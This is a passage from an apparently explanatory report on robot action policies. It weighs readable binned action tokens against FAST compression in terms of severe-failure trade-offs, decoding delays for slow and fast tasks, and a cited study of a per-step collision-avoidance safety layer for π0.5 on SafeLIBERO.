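In the middle column, the binned policy has 290 more minor failures, which together cost as much as 2.9 severe failures if each severe failure costs 100 units. If a severe failure costs 1,000 units, preventing one outweighs all the extra minor failures. In the right-hand column, the binned policy also causes a higher number of severe failures, so engineers have to prevent at least 28% of them to justify using it, however much an injury costs.

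The risk of serious injury therefore supports readable tokens only if the weaker policy's extra failures are mostly harmless. LIBERO success rates don't show whether they are. OpenVLA tended to freeze, while π0-FAST tended to move erratically. If their tokenizers explain this difference, binning might produce fewer dangerous failures even if no one reads the tokens. But the two models also differ in other ways that could explain it.

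### Slow work and fast work

Readable tokens cost least when the robot moves slowly and a pause does no harm. An arm that sorts laboratory samples behind a barrier could work at five actions per second. With one-by-one decoding at the speeds given earlier for an RTX 5090 card, producing one second of motion takes:

| Kind of motion | Actions per second | Binning | FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow work, one arm | 5 | 0.31 s | 0.22 s |
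| Table clearing, one arm | 20 | 0.98 s | 0.27 s |
| Shirt folding, two arms | 50 | 4.57 s | 0.43 s |

If the arm waits for each chunk before moving, the slow task takes about 8% longer with binning than with FAST, and table clearing takes about 57% longer. For shirt folding, the binned policy would take more than four seconds to compute each second of motion.

A supervised pilot is the most promising setting for readable tokens because engineers can investigate every failure, a person can stop the robot, and a failed attempt wastes little more than time. If the engineers find a badly placed camera or faulty demonstrations, fixing the problem also helps a compressed policy that later replaces the readable one. Fixing faults that depend on the tokenizer helps less, because the new policy may fail differently. The developer would still need evidence that readable tokens speed up diagnosis,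 which nobody has yet measured.

When people or objects move near the robot, delay is a hazard. With the LIBERO timings, a hand moving at 1 m/s travels 98 cm while the policy generates a chunk of binned tokens one by one. It travels 24 cm with FAST and 11 cm if the policy produces all the bins in one pass. If the robot then executes a full second of motion without a new observation, the hand can move another metre with any of these methods.

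Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, measured the effect of outdated information on a safety layer for π0.5. They extended SafeLIBERO with an obstacle that crosses part of the scene in 1.5 seconds. One version of the layer located the obstacle only at the start of the episode, and the other updated the positions of all objects at every control step. Averaged over the four suites, the share of episodes with a collision was:

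| Obstacle | No safety layer | Position fixed at the start | Positions updated every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 82.3% | 20.8% | 27.4% |
| Moving | 76.3% | 70.8% | 26.9% |

The fixed version did somewhat better with stationary obstacles, partly because it received the obstacle's exact position from the simulator, but with moving obstacles it was little better than having no safety layer. Updating the positions and correcting the action took 49 milliseconds, just within the 50 available at 20 Hz. The program used one of π0.5's attention heads, which weigh different regions of the image, to infer which object the robot was reaching for and avoid treating it as an obstacle. This inference took 0.8 milliseconds and didn't involve action tokens.

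A fast safety layer can therefore protect people from some of the mistakes of a slow policy. It helps less with contact-rich work, such as pushing a plug into a socket, because the robot has to touch its target. If the plug jams, a low-level controller can limit the force, but the policy has to find a new angle. With one-by-one binning, the policy might keep pushing the wrong way for a second or more. For this kind of work, a developer who wants readable tokens would need parallel decoding or a streaming tokenizer such as ActionCodec2.
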